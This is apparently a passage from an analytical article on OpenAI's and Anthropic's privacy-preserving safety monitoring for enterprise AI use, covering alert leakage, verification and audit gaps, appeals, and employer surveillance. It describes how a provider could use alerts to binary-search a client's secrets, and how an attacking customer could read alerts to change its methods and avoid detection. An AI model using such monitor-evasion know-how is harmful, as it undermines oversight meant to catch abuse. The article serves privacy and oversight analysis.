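OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of alert categories. Suppose there are 16, each with four levels of severity. Then there are

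$$16 \times 4 = 64 = 2^6$$

possible alerts, and each carries at most six bits, the equivalent of six yes-or-no answers. Most sessions produce no alert, and knowing which ones do is also information. If 1% of sessions trigger an alert, the average session reveals at most

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 + 0.01 \times 6 \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}.$$

The first two terms measure whether there was an alert, and the last measures which one it was. A law firm with 10,000 sessions a month would reveal about 1,400 bits, or 176 bytes, in that time. That is roughly the length of one long sentence, which is too little to carry out the firm's documents.

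Even a one-bit alert can reveal valuable information to whoever chose what it detects. Suppose the law firm is advising on a secret takeover, and someone at the provider adds the name of a listed company to the target list. An alert would reveal that the firm's lawyers had discussed that company, and a trader could profit from knowing this.

The snooper can find the takeover target without a good guess. If the target is one of 1,024 companies, the snooper can put half the names on the list, see whether an alert comes back, and then repeat the test on whichever half contains the target. Ten yes-or-no answers identify the company, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A scanner that held all the names and used the 64 possible alerts as a code could identify it in two alerts, because two alerts have $64^2 = 4{,}096$ possible combinations. Besides the six bits in each alert, the provider knows which customer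 the alert concerns and when it arrived.

A fixed format for alerts protects the customer's documents better than it protects the facts in them. Someone has to control the target list to stop the provider from using it to ask improper questions.

Private Safety Processing does give the customer one useful check: the law firm receives the full alert, so a partner could notice that the system had labelled a merger memo as malware. But in the earlier example of a scanner with a 1% false-positive rate, 99% of the flagged sessions were innocent, so one more strange flag would attract little attention. A careful firm could tally its false alarms by subject, and it would have good reason to ask for an explanation if merger memos set off the scanner ten times as often as leases did.

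### What the customer can verify

Both designs improve some of the eight claims that make up the promise of "safety only", and barely touch others.

| Claim | What the customer can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider collects | What arrives in its own storage | That the provider makes no other copy while answering |
| What function it applies | When software reads the stored records | What the software computes |
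| What the target list holds | Which sessions trigger the alerts it receives | The list itself |
| What comes out | The alerts it receives | That the provider gets nothing more |
| Who can read the data | Its own access and key records | Access to the live request |
| How long it lasts | Deletion from its own storage | The life of the index and of any other copy |
| What the provider uses it for | Very little | Every use of the alerts and the index |
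| Who can change any of these | Its own settings | Updates to the monitor and its rules |

Leaving the logs with the customer improves access and retention the most. In the earlier example, the maker of agent B searched its stored logs overnight for competitors. If the logs were in the customer's account, the search would have to read them there, and the customer's storage service could record each read. If the customer also held the encryption keys, its key service could record each decryption. But the maker could still score every session while the model was answering it, and the customer would see nothing unusual.

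The claims in the middle of the table depend largely on where the monitor runs. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. If that means software running inside the customer's account, the customer could block everything except the alert from leaving. But Anthropic warns that customers will pay their cloud provider for reading data and for moving it out of their account (egress). That suggests at least some of the monitoring happens elsewhere, on a copy that the customer has to send.

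The egress bill could serve as a crude audit. A customer that stored 10 GB of logs and paid for 40 GB of egress from the same storage would know that something had read the logs about four times over, but not what the reader was looking for.

The same article distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't, a difference that both companies' announcements tend to blur. Software that the provider wrote has to decrypt the records to scan them. As of early September, neither company had published its monitor's criteria or an independent audit of the design.

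A customer cannot confirm by sending test sessions that the monitor looks only for what the provider says, because it will never hear about a match that the system reports only to the provider. An auditor could read the target list, and remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of the running code, could show that the audited monitor is the one reading the records. Neither company's announcement mentions attestation. The banks seem best placed to demand both an audit and attestation, because they have already negotiated as a group and sharing one auditor would cost each bank little. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the architecture entirely feasible and thinks the difficulty is verifying it.

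Even with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps suspected child-abuse images and may store encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours on the machines that run its models, to speed up later requests.

It is also unclear which records a court could order a provider to hand over. In the newspapers' lawsuit, OpenAI had no record of ZDR customers' prompts to produce. A litigant could now ask for OpenAI's index, which might show which customers had triggered alerts and when. US courts can also require a party to produce documents under its "control", and a judge might have to decide whether that includes records in a customer's account that the provider's software can read. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed the question.

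### Problems that OpenAI's engineers acknowledge

Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali argued that encryption, protected hardware and attestation can provide stronger guarantees than policy alone, while still supporting strong safeguards. Tetali also listed trust boundaries, operational tradeoffs, appeals, incidents and software updates as unsolved problems.

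Appeals are awkward because the customer has to give up some of the privacy it paid for. If the monitor wrongly flags a bank's security test as an attack, OpenAI knows only that it received a severe alert in the cyber category. The bank can explain, but OpenAI can't check the explanation unless the bank shows it the session. A law firm with a privileged document might be unable to share the session, and would have to accept the decision or argue its case in general terms.

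Leaving the logs with the customer can also delay the investigation of an incident. If an attacker used a customer's account to break into a hospital, investigators would want the session logs within hours. The only copy might be held by a company that can't be reached overnight, is unwilling to help or is afraid of being sued. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero data retention (ZDR) moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

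The monitor needs updates to catch new attacks, which brings back the problem of the changing target list. A customer that approved the September version has no obvious way to tell what the December version looks for.

### When the customer is the suspect

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose access key has been stolen wants to know, has records showing which requests it didn't make, and can cancel the key. Anthropic's leading example is a case like this.

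If the customer is running the attack, the same alert warns the attacker. A small consultancy that used Claude to break into other companies could read the alert, learn which of its sessions looked suspicious and change its method. Providers can reduce this risk by screening applicants, and both companies limit access to customers they consider eligible.

OpenAI at least receives an alert, but it would have to decide whether to suspend a paying customer from only a category and a severity. If most flags are false, suspending on every severe one would cut off many innocent businesses. To avoid this, OpenAI can read the flagged content of particular customers after written notice. A provider probably needs some such exception, but it makes a customer's privacy ultimately depend on the provider's judgement of that customer.

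### Who gets neither system

People with personal accounts get neither system. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that data settings for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans stay as they are, and that zero data retention never applied to them. Anthropic also continues to store sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans, including those in Claude Code. A freelance journalist with a $20 subscription therefore has less protection than a bank that uses one of these systems.

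This is partly because a consumer has no cloud storage account for the logs and no security team to review alerts. In the earlier example, reviewing the flags from one million sessions took 841 hours, and under these designs the customer does that work. Small businesses face the same obstacles. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page where businesses apply for access, also warns that applying doesn't guarantee it.

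A provider could offer consumers something similar by encrypting their logs with a key kept on their own phones, but it would also have to decide who reviews the alerts. Sending alerts only to the user would be pointless if the user were planning an attack.

Some agents are also excluded. OpenAI's dedicated endpoint for agents is ineligible for Private Retention, as it already was for ZDR, but customers can build agents on the ordinary responses endpoint, which is eligible. Anthropic plans to support Claude Code.

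### The employer's view of the logs

In both designs, "the customer" is the organisation that signed the contract. The person who types the prompt is usually an employee of that organisation, so leaving the logs with the customer moves them from the AI company to the person's employer. An engineer's manager, who decides on pay and promotion, has far more interest than Anthropic in whether that engineer is looking for another job.

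Employers could often monitor work computers already, and Anthropic found that its customers wanted help extending their staff monitoring to agents. The logs make monitoring staff much easier. An agent's log shows which files an employee opened, how often they needed help and what they asked about in a spare moment. Someone who asked Claude how to report harassment, or whether a pregnancy affects a contract, may have left a readable record in storage that the employer controls. The limits on what the monitor sends to the provider don't restrict the employer, who can read the sessions directly.

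In November 2026 Anthropic introduced Smart Reports, a separate product that analyses how employees use its tools. Its support page describes it as a way to see "how a team uses Claude" and "report on the work getting done", and Anthropic says it anonymises the sessions. *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) calls it workplace surveillance and reports that managers can sort the work by cost and output. The article also notes that outsiders easily identified people in an earlier dataset that Anthropic had anonymised.

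"Spy on your chats" is an exaggeration if managers see only summaries of a team's work. But in a small team, removing names does little to hide who did the work. If only one of eight engineers maintains the payments system, a manager can tell without any technical skill that a summary of "work on payments" and the cost of that work refer to that engineer.

An employer that uses Smart Reports and also keeps logs for safety monitoring has a record of agent sessions collected to catch attackers, and a tool that shows how useful such sessions are for judging staff. Nothing suggests that Smart Reports draws on those logs, but if the employer used them to judge staff, that would be secondary use, just as it would be if the provider did it. In the EU, the employer would have to show that the new purpose was compatible with the original one, and employees who thought they were helping to catch intruders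 could reasonably object.

An employer could limit this by letting only its security team open the logs, recording a reason for each access, and giving the right to read those records to someone the staff trust. Neither provider asks customers to do so in its announcement.
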